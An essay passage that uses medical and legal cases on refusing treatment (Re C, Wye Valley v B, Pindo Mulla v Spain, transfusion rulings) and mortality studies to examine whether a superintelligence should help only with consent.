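# Refusals of effective medical treatment and what they suggest about a superintelligence that helps only with consent

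## Help by consent only, and how medicine judges a refusal

Some people refuse medical treatment that would save a life or prevent a serious disability. Adult Jehovah's Witnesses decline blood transfusions, some parents decline vaccines for their children, and some Deaf parents (the capital marks members of a signing community with its own culture) decline cochlear implants, electronic devices that give a deaf child a form of hearing. Doctors, ethicists and judges have argued over such refusals for decades. Their answers bear on a newer question about superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field.

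Suppose such a system can cure a man's kidney failure with one injection. It explains the injection to him and he says no. Without it he will spend years on dialysis and die early. The system can respect his refusal and let him suffer from an illness it could have cured, or it can cure him against his will.

Opt-in-only help is the rule that a superintelligence gives a person a benefit only if that person, or someone entitled to decide for them, agrees to it. The rule has a price, the remaining suffering, which is the suffering that persists because someone offered effective help and someone refused it. (Suffering that persists because nobody offered help, or because no help worked, is a different matter.) The avoidable-suffering objection turns that price into an argument against the rule:

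1. Some people will go on refusing effective help from a superintelligence, even after it has explained the help as well as anyone could.
2. Their refusals will leave a large amount of serious suffering in place.
3. Giving the help against their will would end that suffering and would do no comparable harm of its own.
4. If so, their refusal is not a good enough reason to leave the suffering in place.
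5. Therefore opt-in-only help is wrong.

Premises 1 to 3 are mostly predictions, and the history of medicine can provide evidence for or against them. Premise 4 is a moral claim. It is easier to accept when the person refusing is a proxy, such as a parent deciding for a child, because the proxy is not the one who suffers.

### Amodei's opt-out problem

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, raised a version of the problem in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which discusses what "powerful AI" could do for health, poverty and government. He worried that people would opt out of the benefits, much as the anti-vaccine movement rejects vaccines and the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, rejected mechanical looms. If the people least able to make good decisions turn down technologies that improve decision-making, they might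 fall further behind with each refusal, which could eventually create a "dystopian underclass".

Amodei called this a difficult problem because "I don't think it is ethically okay to coerce people". That leaves improving people's understanding of science, perhaps with AI's help. He also thought the problem would probably fade, since movements against technology have historically been "more bark than bite". He argued that most people eventually adopt a new technology when the choice is theirs alone, and that the technologies opposition has held back, such as nuclear power, tend to depend on collective political decisions.

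Amodei accepts that the objection's premise 1 holds for a time, rejects premise 4, and expects the amount of suffering in premise 2 to shrink. He bases this forecast on an impression of history and gives no figures. The forecast is also about the number of people who refuse, whereas premise 2 is about suffering, and a small minority of refusers could together suffer a good deal. The feared feedback loop is another reason to doubt the forecast, since the people caught in it would be the last to change their minds.

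Richard D. North (2025) replied differently in *Some extracts from Dario Amodei's 2024 essay*, saying that a person might reasonably opt out of AI on social media, where North thinks it spreads untruth, and opt in to its health benefits. Refusals in medicine are often just as selective. Few patients reject medicine as such, and a doctor has to judge the refusal of a particular treatment at a particular time.

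### Four questions about a refusal

One ancient Hippocratic text advised doctors to conceal most things from the patient, including what the future held. During the twentieth century, an ethic of informed consent replaced that approach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* defines the term as shorthand for consent that is informed, voluntary, and given by someone able to decide. Without such consent, a doctor may not carry out a substantial intervention on a capable adult, even one that would help her and that every doctor recommends, unless other people are in severe danger. Doctors should check a refusal for the same three conditions, and make a fourth check if it fails any of them.

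*Is the patient informed?* The doctor must explain what the treatment involves and what will probably happen without it, and the patient must understand. A misunderstanding does not automatically let the doctor decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a capable adult who refuses a safe and urgent operation because of a plain factual mistake, with no time to correct it. Current practice still forbids the surgeon to restrain him and operate. Some philosophers think this is too strict, since the man is not really choosing the disability that will follow from his refusal.

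Doctors judging a refusal ask whether the patient has capacity, which is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the information relevant to a decision and to communicate a choice. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets the test in England and Wales. Section 1 requires everyone to assume that a person has capacity unless it is shown that he lacks it. Nobody may treat him as unable to decide before taking all practicable steps to help him do so, or "merely because he makes an unwise decision".

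Under section 3 of the Act, a person is unable to make a decision if he cannot do any one of these:

- understand the information relevant to the decision;
- retain that information;
- use or weigh it as part of the process of deciding;
- communicate the decision, by speech, sign language or any other means.

The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way or of not deciding. Remembering this information for a short time can be enough. Section 2 of the Act requires that the inability to decide result from a permanent or temporary impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. The test applies to a particular matter at a particular time, so a man may be unable to manage his money but still able to refuse an operation.

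Anyone who doubts a patient's capacity to refuse treatment must prove that the patient lacks it. *Heart of England NHS Foundation Trust v JB*, by 39 Essex Chambers, describes a 2014 case about a woman who refused an amputation. One doctor had recorded that she was "unable to clearly show" she had considered the operation, and another that one needed to be certain of her capacity. The judge thought both doctors had reversed the burden of proof, because the hospital had to prove incapacity on the balance of probabilities.

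The leading English case on whether a refusal is voluntary is Re T, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1992. T signed a form refusing blood under the influence of her mother, a devout Jehovah's Witness, and possibly without knowing that she might need a transfusion to survive. Her father asked the court to let the doctors transfuse her, and the court held that they had acted lawfully. Lord Donaldson nevertheless said that an adult may refuse treatment for reasons that are rational, irrational, unknown or non-existent, though the graver the refusal, the more capacity the patient needs. *The Right to Choose* (1994), a commentary in the Singapore Journal of Legal Studies, accepts that the result was humane but points out that T was a sane woman of normal intelligence with written instructions, and suggests that in a borderline case the judges preferred paternalism to autonomy. That suspicion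 is fair, because most people take their religion from someone close to them, so a court that wants to save a life can usually find an influence to blame.

If a patient cannot make the decision herself, she may have left an advance directive, a recorded decision about future treatment that is meant to bind doctors. A proxy may also have authority to decide for her. If there is neither, English doctors and judges must act in her best interests. That standard once came close to allowing whatever medicine recommended, but the Mental Capacity Act 2005 now obliges the decision-maker to consider her past and present wishes and feelings, and the beliefs and values that would have influenced her decision if she had been able to make it.

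### Re C: a refusal by a man with schizophrenia

The statutory test draws heavily on the case of a man known only as C, which the High Court heard in October 1993 and which was reported in 1994. C was 68 and had chronic paranoid schizophrenia. He had spent almost thirty years in Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, after being moved there from prison, where he was serving seven years for a stabbing. According to *Capacity* (2023), a short history by Robert Wheeler, director of clinical law at an NHS hospital, C's delusions included an international medical career in which he had never lost a patient.

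In September 1993 C developed gangrene in one foot. A vascular surgeon expected him to die very soon unless his leg was amputated below the knee, and put his chance of survival with more conservative treatment at 15 per cent at best. C said he would "rather die with two feet than live with one". He agreed to antibiotics and a smaller operation to remove the dead tissue, which averted the immediate danger. The hospital would not rule out amputating in the future, so C asked the court to forbid it.

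The doctors disagreed about whether C could decide for himself. His own psychiatrist thought he could not, but nobody had told her that the smaller operation had reduced the risk, and Mr Justice Thorpe thought her belief that C would soon die had affected her assessment. An outside psychiatrist thought the illness had reduced C's capacity but not destroyed it. The surgeon had known many patients who refused to lose a limb, so he did not find C's refusal odd. He also said that the amputation itself carried a 15 per cent risk of death.

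Thorpe divided such a decision into three stages, set out at the time in The Independent's law report, *Patient can refuse treatment*: taking in and retaining the information, believing it, and weighing it to reach a choice. He found that C had managed all three, and he barred the hospital from amputating, then or later, without C's written consent, so the order worked rather like an advance directive. *The Right to Choose* counts Re C as the only case in its line, from 1989 onwards, in which the court left the decision with the patient, though it acknowledges that cases seldom reach a judge unless the patient's capacity is already in serious doubt.

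When Parliament wrote the 2005 Act, it kept most of Thorpe's scheme but, as Wheeler notes, replaced believing the information with "using" it. C would meet three of the four requirements of the present test, since he understood what the surgeon proposed, remembered it and gave a plain answer. It is less clear that he could use or weigh the information. The outside psychiatrist, whose opinion Thorpe preferred, had said that C could take the information in but did not really believe it and could not evaluate it. Thorpe concluded that C believed it "in his own way". Another judge with the same evidence and the modern wording might have decided against C, who might then have lost his leg.

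C kept his foot, and Wheeler has reason to think that he lived at least ten more years and died of heart disease. Premise 3 fails here, because a forced amputation would have taken C's leg when a smaller operation, which he agreed to, was enough to remove the danger. But it would be rash to conclude much from this case. The surgeon had estimated that C had about one chance in seven of surviving without amputation, and the emergency was over by the time Thorpe ruled, so the judge did not have to let C die in order to uphold his refusal.

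### Wye Valley v B: wishes without capacity

Mr Justice Peter Jackson heard the case of *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* in 2015. B was 73, had diabetes, and had been mentally ill for half a century. The infection in his foot had reached the bone, and the flesh was putrefying. A surgeon expected him to die within days, or a week or two at most. With an amputation he might live for about three years, though the estimate's author called it a "very approximate guess".

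B failed the capacity test. He heard the voices of angels and the Virgin Mary, which told him whether to take his medication. He believed his leg would recover if the staff cared for it properly and let him use it. When anyone tried to discuss the options, he became agitated and ended the conversation. Jackson found that B could not weigh the medical evidence, so the court had to decide what was in his best interests, starting from a strong presumption in favour of keeping him alive.

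Both the hospital and the Official Solicitor, who represented B because he could not instruct lawyers for himself, supported the operation. So did the psychiatric expert, by a very fine margin, though he admitted in evidence that he did not know where the balance lay. Jackson went to see B in hospital, talked with him for more than an hour, and refused permission to operate against his will. (If B changed his mind, the surgeons could go ahead.)

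Jackson's reasons were specific to B. "There is a difference between fighting on someone's behalf and just fighting them," he wrote. B had opposed amputation for about a year and told the judge that he was not afraid of dying. Staff would have had to sedate him to overcome his resistance and keep him sedated through his outrage afterwards. He would never live in his own home again, and recovery would take up much of the time that the operation added to his life. The missing foot would be a continual reminder that others had not respected his wishes and, he would believe, had acted against God's.

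Jackson rejected the hospital's argument that the views of a person without capacity carry less weight in principle. Such a patient's wishes no longer settle the matter automatically, but there is no theoretical limit to the weight they may deserve, and in some cases they will deserve none. Jackson compared B, an old man, with a capable 20-year-old who refuses blood on religious grounds. The 20-year-old's wishes must always prevail, a rule that courts have applied to adult Jehovah's Witnesses. Jackson said it could not be right for B's wishes always to be overruled.

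Lucy Series (2016), in *The place of wishes and feelings in best interests decisions*, calls the case influential, and Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity is not an off switch* welcomes it as a sign that judges now see the danger in treating the loss of capacity as the point where a person's wishes suddenly stop counting. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had proposed a presumption that an incapable person's wishes decide the question unless there is good reason otherwise. Jackson did not go that far because he thought the presumption would only start arguments about what counts as a good reason.

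Both men had severe mental illness, and both succeeded in refusing amputation. C had capacity, so nobody was entitled to ask whether he had chosen well, but the judge did ask this about B, who lacked capacity. B's case is more instructive for premise 3 because Jackson had to list the harms of forced treatment. Much of the harm would have come from amputation itself, and a superintelligence with a painless cure would avoid the sedation, the lost limb and the nursing home. But B would still know that others had overpowered him.

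### The harm principle and two kinds of paternalism

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is the best-known defence of the rule that a capable adult's refusal is final. Mill's harm principle is that others may coerce a competent adult only to prevent harm to other people. His own good, physical or moral, "is not a sufficient warrant". Under this principle, a health authority may isolate a man with infectious tuberculosis who refuses treatment, but a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling man whose tumour threatens nobody else. Others may still reason with him, persuade him and even beg him. Mill excluded children because he thought they still needed protection against their own actions.

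Mill defended the principle by its utility rather than as an abstract right, so his argument depends on facts. He wrote that the most ordinary man or woman knows their own feelings and circumstances immeasurably better than anyone else can, and that a society that interferes will probably do it in the wrong place. Those claims are plausible about Victorian officials but less clearly true of a system that might predict a patient's feelings better than the patient can. In an exception that now reads badly, Mill accepted despotism over "barbarians", provided that it improved them, until they could learn from free discussion. An advocate of overriding refusals could not extend this exception to all human beings by comparing them with a superintelligence, because adults who can respond to argument are past the stage at which Mill allowed compulsion.

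The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interference with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, solely because the one interfering believes it will do them good. Soft paternalism overrides only choices that are uninformed or not voluntary, as when a nurse stops a delirious patient from pulling out his breathing tube and asks him again when his head is clear. Hard paternalism also overrides informed and voluntary choices, as when a doctor transfuses a Jehovah's Witness who understands that she will die without blood and has freely refused it.

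It also helps to ask whether the patient is mistaken about means or about ends. B made an error of fact when he thought that using his foot would help to heal it. C preferred death to life with one foot, and anyone who called that an error would have to say that C's values were wrong.

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, allow paternalism when it does more good than harm. Other philosophers allow it when a short restriction protects a person's freedom in the long run, or when everyone, thinking clearly in advance, would agree to it, as most people might agree to brief restraint during a suicidal depression. Followers of Kant tend to reject it outright, because they think overruling an adult's decision treats that adult as a mere means to their own good. The dispute also affects premise 3. If part of a good life is having others respect one's decisions, then fewer symptoms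 and a longer life don't by themselves show that a patient is better off after forced treatment.

That reply has limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no theory of well-being implies that choosing for oneself always makes a life go better. Some Witnesses believe that they must refuse blood but not that a forced transfusion would damn them or breach their integrity, and for them the transfusion might not ruin the life it saved. The same entry anticipates cases in which patients refuse treatment that highly reliable algorithms predict they would be glad to have had. Welfare alone cannot justify opt-in-only help in cases like these, so its defender must rely on premise 4 and hold that a person's body is theirs to withhold, or that nobody should live at the mercy of a more powerful agent, however kind.

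Soft paternalism does little to support the objection. Opt-in-only help already allows a proxy to accept treatment for a delirious patient, and a superintelligence that explains things well would correct many misunderstandings before anyone answered. The remaining people understand the offer and freely refuse it, so the objection applies to them only if hard paternalism is justified.

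## An adult who refused blood: Pindo Mulla v. Spain

Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood are a clear example of people who understand an offer of life-saving help and freely decline it. They believe that the instruction to Christians in the Acts of the Apostles to "abstain from blood" forbids transfusion. They generally want to recover, and they accept treatment that does not involve blood. The leading European decision on such a refusal is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024), about a woman who had signed three refusals before doctors in Madrid transfused her.

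### Three signed refusals and a fax

Rosa Edelmira Pindo Mulla, an Ecuadorian living in the Spanish town of Soria, learned in 2017 that she had a fibroid, a growth in the womb. Doctors at the public hospital advised her to have her womb and fallopian tubes removed. By her account, she agreed but told them she would not accept blood.

On 4 August 2017, expecting surgery, she signed two documents. In an advance directive she refused whole blood and the primary blood components (red cells, white cells, platelets and plasma) under any circumstances, even if doctors thought she needed them to survive. She accepted fluids that increase blood volume and every treatment that did not use blood. She named two friends to speak for her if she could not, signed before three witnesses, and lodged the directive with the regional register. It was also in the national register. The other document was a power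 of attorney in similar terms, which she said she carried with her.

In June 2018 Pindo Mulla began to bleed heavily. On 5 June her haemoglobin, the substance in red cells that carries oxygen, measured 12.2 grams per decilitre. Late on 6 June a gynaecologist proposed a transfusion. She refused, and both signed the hospital's consent form to record her refusal. By the morning of 7 June her haemoglobin was 4.7, and Spain's government later told the court that anything below 5 puts a patient's life in imminent danger. That day a haematologist warned her that she might die if the bleeding worsened, and noted that she still refused.

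The Soria doctors respected her refusal and looked for another treatment. They arranged to send her 240 kilometres by ambulance to La Paz, a Madrid hospital known for treating patients without blood transfusions, where specialists might be able to block the arteries feeding the fibroid. She agreed to go because she understood that La Paz could treat her without one.

Pindo Mulla was in the ambulance by 12.12 p.m., conscious and bleeding only a little. Soon afterwards the doctor travelling with her phoned a doctor at La Paz to warn that she might be in cardiac arrest by the time she arrived, and Pindo Mulla herself told the La Paz doctor that she refused blood. At 12.36 three La Paz anaesthetists faxed a duty judge in Madrid to ask what to do. Without giving her name or age, they wrote that a Jehovah's Witness was on her way with dangerously low haemoglobin and that she had "verbally expressed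 her rejection of all types of treatment".

The judge consulted the local prosecutor and a forensic doctor whose only information was the fax. The forensic doctor confirmed the danger but added that nobody yet knew whether the patient was able to give or refuse consent. The prosecutor saw no reliable evidence of a refusal. Nobody told the judge that the patient was refusing only blood, that she had signed a consent form the night before, or that two registers held her advance directive. At 1.36 p.m. the judge authorised any medical or surgical measures necessary to save the patient's life.

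Pindo Mulla reached La Paz between 2.20 and 2.50 p.m. The staff gave her the highest score on the standard scale of consciousness. They decided that she needed surgery at once and skipped the usual consent procedure. Nobody mentioned the judge's order or told her that surgeons were about to remove her womb, so she still expected the smaller procedure. She did not repeat her refusal or produce a document. The operation began at about 3 p.m., she bled heavily, and the doctors gave her three transfusions of red cells. When they told her the next day, she objected, and she later described the transfusions as "like a rape of my person".

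The Spanish courts rejected her complaint. The appeal court in Madrid held that a refusal had to be in writing, and the copy of the consent form she had obtained from the hospital lacked her signature. The original was signed, and nobody has explained the difference. The court also held that her advance directive did not apply because she had been able to decide for herself at the time of the operation. On that view, the doctors should have asked her, but they did not.

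### What the Grand Chamber decided

Seventeen judges of the Grand Chamber, which hears the European Court of Human Rights' most important cases, gave judgment on 17 September 2024. They decided the case under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, read in the light of Article 9, which protects religion. They began with a competent adult's freedom to refuse treatment, even if the refusal is fatal. But Article 8 allows exceptions, and Article 2 obliges the state to protect life. In an emergency the state must both respect the patient's freedom to refuse and protect the patient's life.

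The judges reconciled the two by setting out what doctors must know before a refusal of life-saving treatment binds them in an emergency:

- the patient had legal capacity, decided freely and understood what the refusal would mean;
- the medical staff know that the refusal exists;
- the refusal is clear, specific and unambiguous, and applies to the situation;
- it is still the patient's position.

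If doctors have reasonable grounds to doubt any of these, they must make reasonable efforts to find out what the patient wants. How much effort is reasonable depends on the circumstances. If the doubt remains, the duty to protect life prevails, and urgent treatment does not count as a failure to respect the patient's autonomy.

The judges left each country free to decide whether advance directives bind doctors. A survey of 39 other European states found that 17 formally recognised directives, seven respected earlier refusals without detailed rules, and 15 had no specific provision. Spain had chosen to make directives binding, so its system had to work for the patients who relied on it.

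The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found that Spain had violated Article 8 in the way it reached the decision to treat Pindo Mulla. The judge had acted on incomplete and partly false information about her wishes. The judge's order did not address whether Pindo Mulla could still decide for herself, and in effect it transferred the decision to the doctors without her knowledge. The higher Spanish courts did not correct these errors. The Grand Chamber did not hold that the transfusions themselves were the violation, and it accepted that the doctors had saved her life.

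The finding was unanimous, according to the Council of Europe's *ECHR Grand Chamber ruling against Spain*, and Spain had to pay her 12,000 euros in damages. Eight of the seventeen judges opposed awarding damages, arguing that doctors would become afraid to act if every emergency transfusion that later proved unwelcome counted as a violation.

Two other judges complained that the Grand Chamber had done too little for autonomy. Judge Ktistakis, joined by Judge Mourou-Vikström, called its approach "rather paternalistic" and pointed out that Pindo Mulla had never relied on the right to life. Lesseliers (2024), in *Pindo Mulla v. Spain*, a commentary for the blog Strasbourg Observers, agrees. He argues that rights can properly conflict only when they belong to different people, and that a procedural review would have reached the same result under almost any right. Pindo Mulla wanted a ruling that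 her refusal should have prevailed, but she received compensation for a flawed process. Lesseliers suspects that the Court was protecting its earlier decisions on assisted dying, in which it had avoided recognising a right to die.

The critics are right that the Grand Chamber did not go into how the duty judge should have decided, and the eight judges who opposed damages acknowledged this. If a hospital sends a judge the full facts and still receives permission to transfuse, it will find only general principles in the judgment. The critics are less persuasive about the right to life. Some patients arrive unconscious with unclear wishes, and any rule has to tell doctors what to do for them.

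Pindo Mulla was not such a patient. Spain's government argued that the doctors could not treat her refusal the night before as final, because some La Paz patients change their minds once they realise they may die. That is a good reason to ask a patient again, but the doctors did not ask her, even though she was conscious.

### How courts came to accept an adult's refusal

Courts in the 1960s disagreed about whether an adult could refuse blood. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Blood transfusions and medical care against religious beliefs*, a New York judge allowed Jacob Dilgard, aged 69, to refuse a transfusion in 1962, and Dilgard died. A year later a judge in Washington made the opposite decision, which he explained in the D.C. Circuit's *Application of the President and Directors of Georgetown College, Inc* (1964).

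In September 1963 Jessie Jones, who was 25 and had a seven-month-old child, came to Georgetown University's hospital after losing two thirds of her blood from a ruptured ulcer. She and her husband were Jehovah's Witnesses and refused a transfusion. The hospital's lawyers asked a trial judge for permission to give one, and he said no. At four o'clock that afternoon they went to J. Skelly Wright, a judge of the federal appeals court, who drove to the hospital. The doctors told him that Jones would die without blood and had a better than even chance with it. When he spoke to her, the only words he could make out were "Against my will." He asked whether she would oppose a transfusion if the court allowed it, and understood her to indicate that it would not then be her responsibility. He signed the order at 5.20.

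Jones recovered and asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, but it declined. Three judges wanted to strike Wright's orders from the record because they thought no proper case had ever been before him. One of them, Warren Burger, also thought that the "right to be let alone", a phrase made famous by the Supreme Court judge Louis Brandeis, was meant by Brandeis to protect foolish and even absurd ideas, such as refusing medical treatment at great risk.

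The change is easier to see in the Supreme Court of Illinois' *In Re Estate of Brooks* (1965). Bernice Brooks, who was in a Chicago hospital with a peptic ulcer, had told her doctor repeatedly over two years that she would not accept blood. She and her husband had signed a release protecting the doctor and the hospital from civil liability, and she had been assured that nobody would press her again. In May 1964 the doctor and several state lawyers nevertheless went to court without telling the family. The court appointed a conservator, an official with power to decide for her, who consented to a transfusion.

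The Supreme Court of Illinois reversed the orders. It accepted that Brooks might have been too weak to decide by the time of the transfusion, but held that this did not cancel the refusal she had made earlier with full knowledge of the risk. Even if her beliefs were "unwise, foolish or ridiculous", the court held, the state could not impose a treatment that her religion forbade in her last hours unless there was an overriding danger to society.

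A Canadian case extended this protection to a patient the doctor had never been able to consult. In June 1979 Georgette Malette, aged 57, arrived unconscious at a hospital in Kirkland Lake, Ontario, after a head-on collision that killed her husband. A nurse found a card in her purse, signed but not dated or witnessed, in which Malette refused blood as a Jehovah's Witness. David Shulman, the doctor on duty, knew about the card but gave her blood when her condition worsened. He continued after her daughter arrived and told him to stop. Malette recovered well and sued him.

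The trial judge praised Shulman's skill and thought he might well have saved Malette's life, but ordered him to pay her $20,000 for battery, the legal wrong of touching someone without consent. The Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the award in *Malette v. Shulman* (1990). Shulman had said that Malette might have changed her religion, signed under pressure from family or friends, not understood the risks, or changed her mind if she had been awake to hear his advice. The courts found no evidence of any of these. A doctor may normally treat an unconscious person on the assumption that she would want help, but Malette had told him in the only way she could that she did not want a blood transfusion.

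*Malette* protects advance refusals more strongly than *Pindo Mulla* does. The Ontario trial judge held that a refusal does not depend on the patient's understanding of the risks, whereas the European Court of Human Rights requires the patient to be aware of the implications. The undated card in *Malette* might also have failed the European requirement that a refusal reflect the patient's current position.

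### The grounds for overriding an adult

One of Wright's reasons for overriding Jones was her baby. The state does not let parents abandon their children, he argued, so it should not allow "this most ultimate of voluntary abandonments". The Illinois judges said that the state might well have an overriding interest when a patient has young children who could become its wards, but that Brooks's children were adults. *Authorization of Involuntary Blood Transfusion for Adult Jehovah's Witness Held Unconstitutional* (1966), a note in the Michigan Law Review, accordingly describes the holding as one about a patient with only adult children. The argument from dependants has some force, since a child suffers when a parent dies. But it would also count against letting parents of infants climb mountains or join the army, which states allow, and it would be odd if a mother had less control over her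 own body than over her choice of career.

The state's interest in preserving life was a broader ground, and courts have narrowed it more clearly. Lawyers defending Brooks's transfusion had cited cases on compulsory vaccination, polygamy and snake handling in church. The Supreme Court of Illinois replied that those cases concerned contagion or acts that harmed public welfare, and that Brooks had done nothing to endanger anyone. The Ontario Court of Appeal likewise held that the state may override a patient's wishes to protect the community's health, but may not force a competent adult to accept treatment to preserve her own life. Both rulings come close to Mill's harm principle. In *Pindo Mulla*, the court also invoked the state's duty to protect life, but mainly as a rule for cases of doubt.

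Wright also considered suicide, which was still a crime in some places. If the law may stop a person from killing himself, it might also be able to stop him from refusing life-saving treatment. Wright set this argument aside because Jones did not want to die, and death was for her "an unwanted side effect of a religious scruple". He then used her wish to live as a reason to transfuse her. The European judges used the same wish in Pindo Mulla's case to distinguish it from cases about assisted dying.

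The remaining issue was that doctors feared prosecution or a lawsuit if they let a patient die. Burger replied that the hospital's financial claim failed because Jones and her husband had offered to sign a waiver. Wright doubted that a waiver could prevent a criminal prosecution. After *Malette*, doctors in Ontario also had to fear a lawsuit if they transfused a patient against her instructions.

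The courts did not all change at once. In *United States v. George* (1965), a federal district judge in Connecticut authorised transfusions for a Witness whose mother, who did not share his faith, wanted him to have them. The judge thought the case resembled Jones's in most significant respects.

### Dying for a false belief

Someone who thinks these rulings are wrong can begin with what the patients themselves wanted. Pindo Mulla wanted to live and to obey God. If God does not forbid transfusion, a transfusion would have served both aims, and without it she would have died because of a mistake about what Acts requires. On this view she was mistaken about means, as B was about his foot, and those who overrode her were helping her get what she wanted. Death would also have left her no chance to reconsider, as Witness leaders themselves did when they revised their teaching on blood in 2026.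 The eight judges who opposed damages in Strasbourg made a related point when they called life a precondition for every other right, including freedom of religion.

Courts usually reply that they should not decide whether a religious belief is true. The Supreme Court of Illinois recalled that European and colonial governments had punished people for worshipping in ways they considered wrong, and quoted an earlier ruling that the reasonableness of a belief is a matter for the individual's conscience. This is a sound rule for judges, who are not trained to determine what God commands and may share the majority's prejudices. It explains why officials should not enforce a theological opinion, but it does not show that a Witness loses nothing if she dies for a mistaken belief.

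The Ontario trial judge and many ethicists also reply that people properly hold some things to be more important than life. The judge mentioned soldiers, police officers, parents who die protecting their children, and religious martyrs. We do not usually ask whether a soldier's cause was just before deciding whether he was entitled to risk his life for it. This reply does not depend on the limits of courts and is stronger, but its defenders ought to admit that someone who would have been grateful to live may die.

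The court cases give some evidence about how patients feel after a forced transfusion. All four women survived, but Jones petitioned the full court, Brooks appealed, Malette sued, and Pindo Mulla spent six years in litigation. Wright had reasoned that Jones's religion forbade only her consent, so his order would give her the life she wanted "without sacrifice of her religious beliefs". Four weeks later, Jones told the D.C. Circuit that the order had violated her conscience.

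This does not show that most Witnesses feel the same. A patient who is relieved that a judge took the decision away from her has no reason to sue, so she rarely appears in the law reports. George had not asked the Connecticut judge to lift the order by the time the judge wrote his opinion, but we cannot tell from that whether George was content. The cases count against premise 3 of the avoidable-suffering objection for some patients, since a forced transfusion can do serious harm even when it saves a life, but they do not show how common that harm is.

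### The rule a superintelligence would inherit

A superintelligence that followed these rulings would ask a conscious and capable adult what she wants and treat her answer as final. If she could not answer, it would follow an earlier refusal that was clear, specific, free and current. If it had real grounds for doubt, it would try to resolve the doubt by checking records and asking her representatives. If the doubt remained and she was about to die, it would save her.

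The last step is an exception to opt-in-only help. Under a strict version of that rule, an unconscious stranger would be left to bleed to death, because neither she nor anyone entitled to decide for her has agreed to treatment. The Ontario Court of Appeal faced the same difficulty with the emergency rule for doctors. Some lawyers say the unconscious patient has given implied consent, but the court thought it more accurate to say that necessity permits the doctor to act without consent. The exception is justified because a patient wrongly treated may suffer a grave violation but survives to complain and make her wishes clearer for the future, while a patient wrongly left untreated dies.

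The default is also limited to urgent treatment. It would not permit a superintelligence to cure the man with kidney failure who can still say no, or to give an unconscious patient benefits that could wait until she wakes. And a superintelligence would need the default less often than a doctor does. In Pindo Mulla's case, it could have searched both registers, telephoned her two friends and spoken to her in the ambulance before the anaesthetists finished writing their fax. It would then have known that she refused blood and accepted everything else.

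A system determined to save her could still misuse the default by looking for reasons to doubt her refusal. Shulman thought of four reasons why Malette's card might not express her wishes, and similar doubts are possible about almost any advance refusal. The Ontario courts required some evidence that these reasons applied to Malette. That requirement would matter even more for a superintelligence, because it could always think of another reason for doubt.

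## What refusing blood cost, and the 2026 change in Jehovah's Witness teaching

Jones, Brooks, Malette and Pindo Mulla all received blood, so their cases cannot show how much harm comes from going without it. To find out, researchers have studied patients whose doctors respected their refusals.

### Deaths after surgery and in childbirth

*Mortality and morbidity in patients with very low postoperative Hb levels* (Carson, 2002) examined the records of adults who had surgery between 1981 and 1994 and declined red cells for religious reasons. Of the 2,083 patients, 300 had a haemoglobin level of 8 grams per decilitre or less after the operation. (Most healthy adults have at least 12.) None of the patients between 7.1 and 8.0 died in hospital within 30 days, although 9.4 per cent had a heart attack, an irregular heartbeat, heart failure or an infection. Of those between 4.1 and 5.0, 34.4 per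 cent died. Pindo Mulla's level was 4.7 before her surgery began.

After adjusting for age, heart disease and severity of illness, Carson estimated that the odds of death rose 2.5 times with each 1 g/dL drop in hemoglobin. On that estimate, a patient's odds of death at 5 g/dL are about sixteen times those of a similar patient at 8 g/dL.

These figures do not isolate the effect of refusing blood. Haemoglobin usually falls that far because the patient has bled heavily, which can also kill people who accept transfusions, and Carson had no comparison group of such people. The records could understate the danger, since surgeons may have declined to operate on the Witnesses most likely to bleed. Few patients had haemoglobin levels as low as 4.1 to 5.0, so the true death rate in that range could be anywhere from 19 to 53 per cent.

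Shander (2014), in *An Update on Mortality and Morbidity in Patients*, repeated the analysis with 293 patients who had surgery between 2003 and 2012, all but five of them Witnesses. About 8 per cent died, and each gram of haemoglobin lost per decilitre of blood multiplied the adjusted odds of death by 1.8. Fewer patients than in Carson's study reached the lowest haemoglobin levels, possibly because doctors had become better at looking after them. But all the patients were treated at a centre that specialised in managing without transfusion, and Witnesses in ordinary hospitals may have done worse.

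Childbirth is in one way a better test, because most of the women are young and healthy. NEJM Clinician summarised a Dutch study of maternal deaths between 1983 and 2007. Witnesses accounted for a fifth of all deaths from obstetric bleeding. Their overall death rate was 68 per 100,000 live births, six times that of the general population, and their risk of dying from bleeding was 130 times higher. The researchers called refusing red cells "an important factor" in the deaths, according to Religion News Service's *Jehovah's Witnesses more likely to die in childbirth, study finds*. Even so, 68 per 100,000 is about one death in 1,500 births, so the great majority of Witness mothers survived.

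Severe complications of childbirth are more common than deaths. *Safe motherhood*, a thesis based on two years of births across the Netherlands, put the risk of these complications for Witnesses at 3.1 times the usual risk. Auditors reviewed a selection of severe cases from the whole population, not just Witnesses, and found substandard care in 80 per cent of them. Better care might therefore have prevented some of the harm to Witnesses, even without blood transfusions.

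The most recent figures come from *Maternal Mortality and Severe Maternal Morbidity Among Jehovah's Witnesses and Others Declining Blood Products* (Green, Abelman and colleagues, 2026), which covered 160,516 pregnancies at seven hospitals in New York. Staff asked every patient on admission whether she would accept blood, and 373 of the 1,107 who refused were Witnesses. The researchers reported a death rate among Witnesses more than 60 times that of the general obstetric population, but that figure is based on a single death, and the statistical range they gave for the ratio runs from 7.5 to 498. Severe complications other than transfusion itself were also more frequent among Witnesses, at 3.5 per cent against 1.6 per cent among women who accepted blood, but after adjustment the difference could have been due to chance.

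All this supports the claim in premise 2 of the avoidable-suffering objection that refusals cause serious harm. Most of that harm falls on the few patients who bleed badly, and refusing blood does little or no harm to the rest.

### Heart surgery and medicine that spares blood

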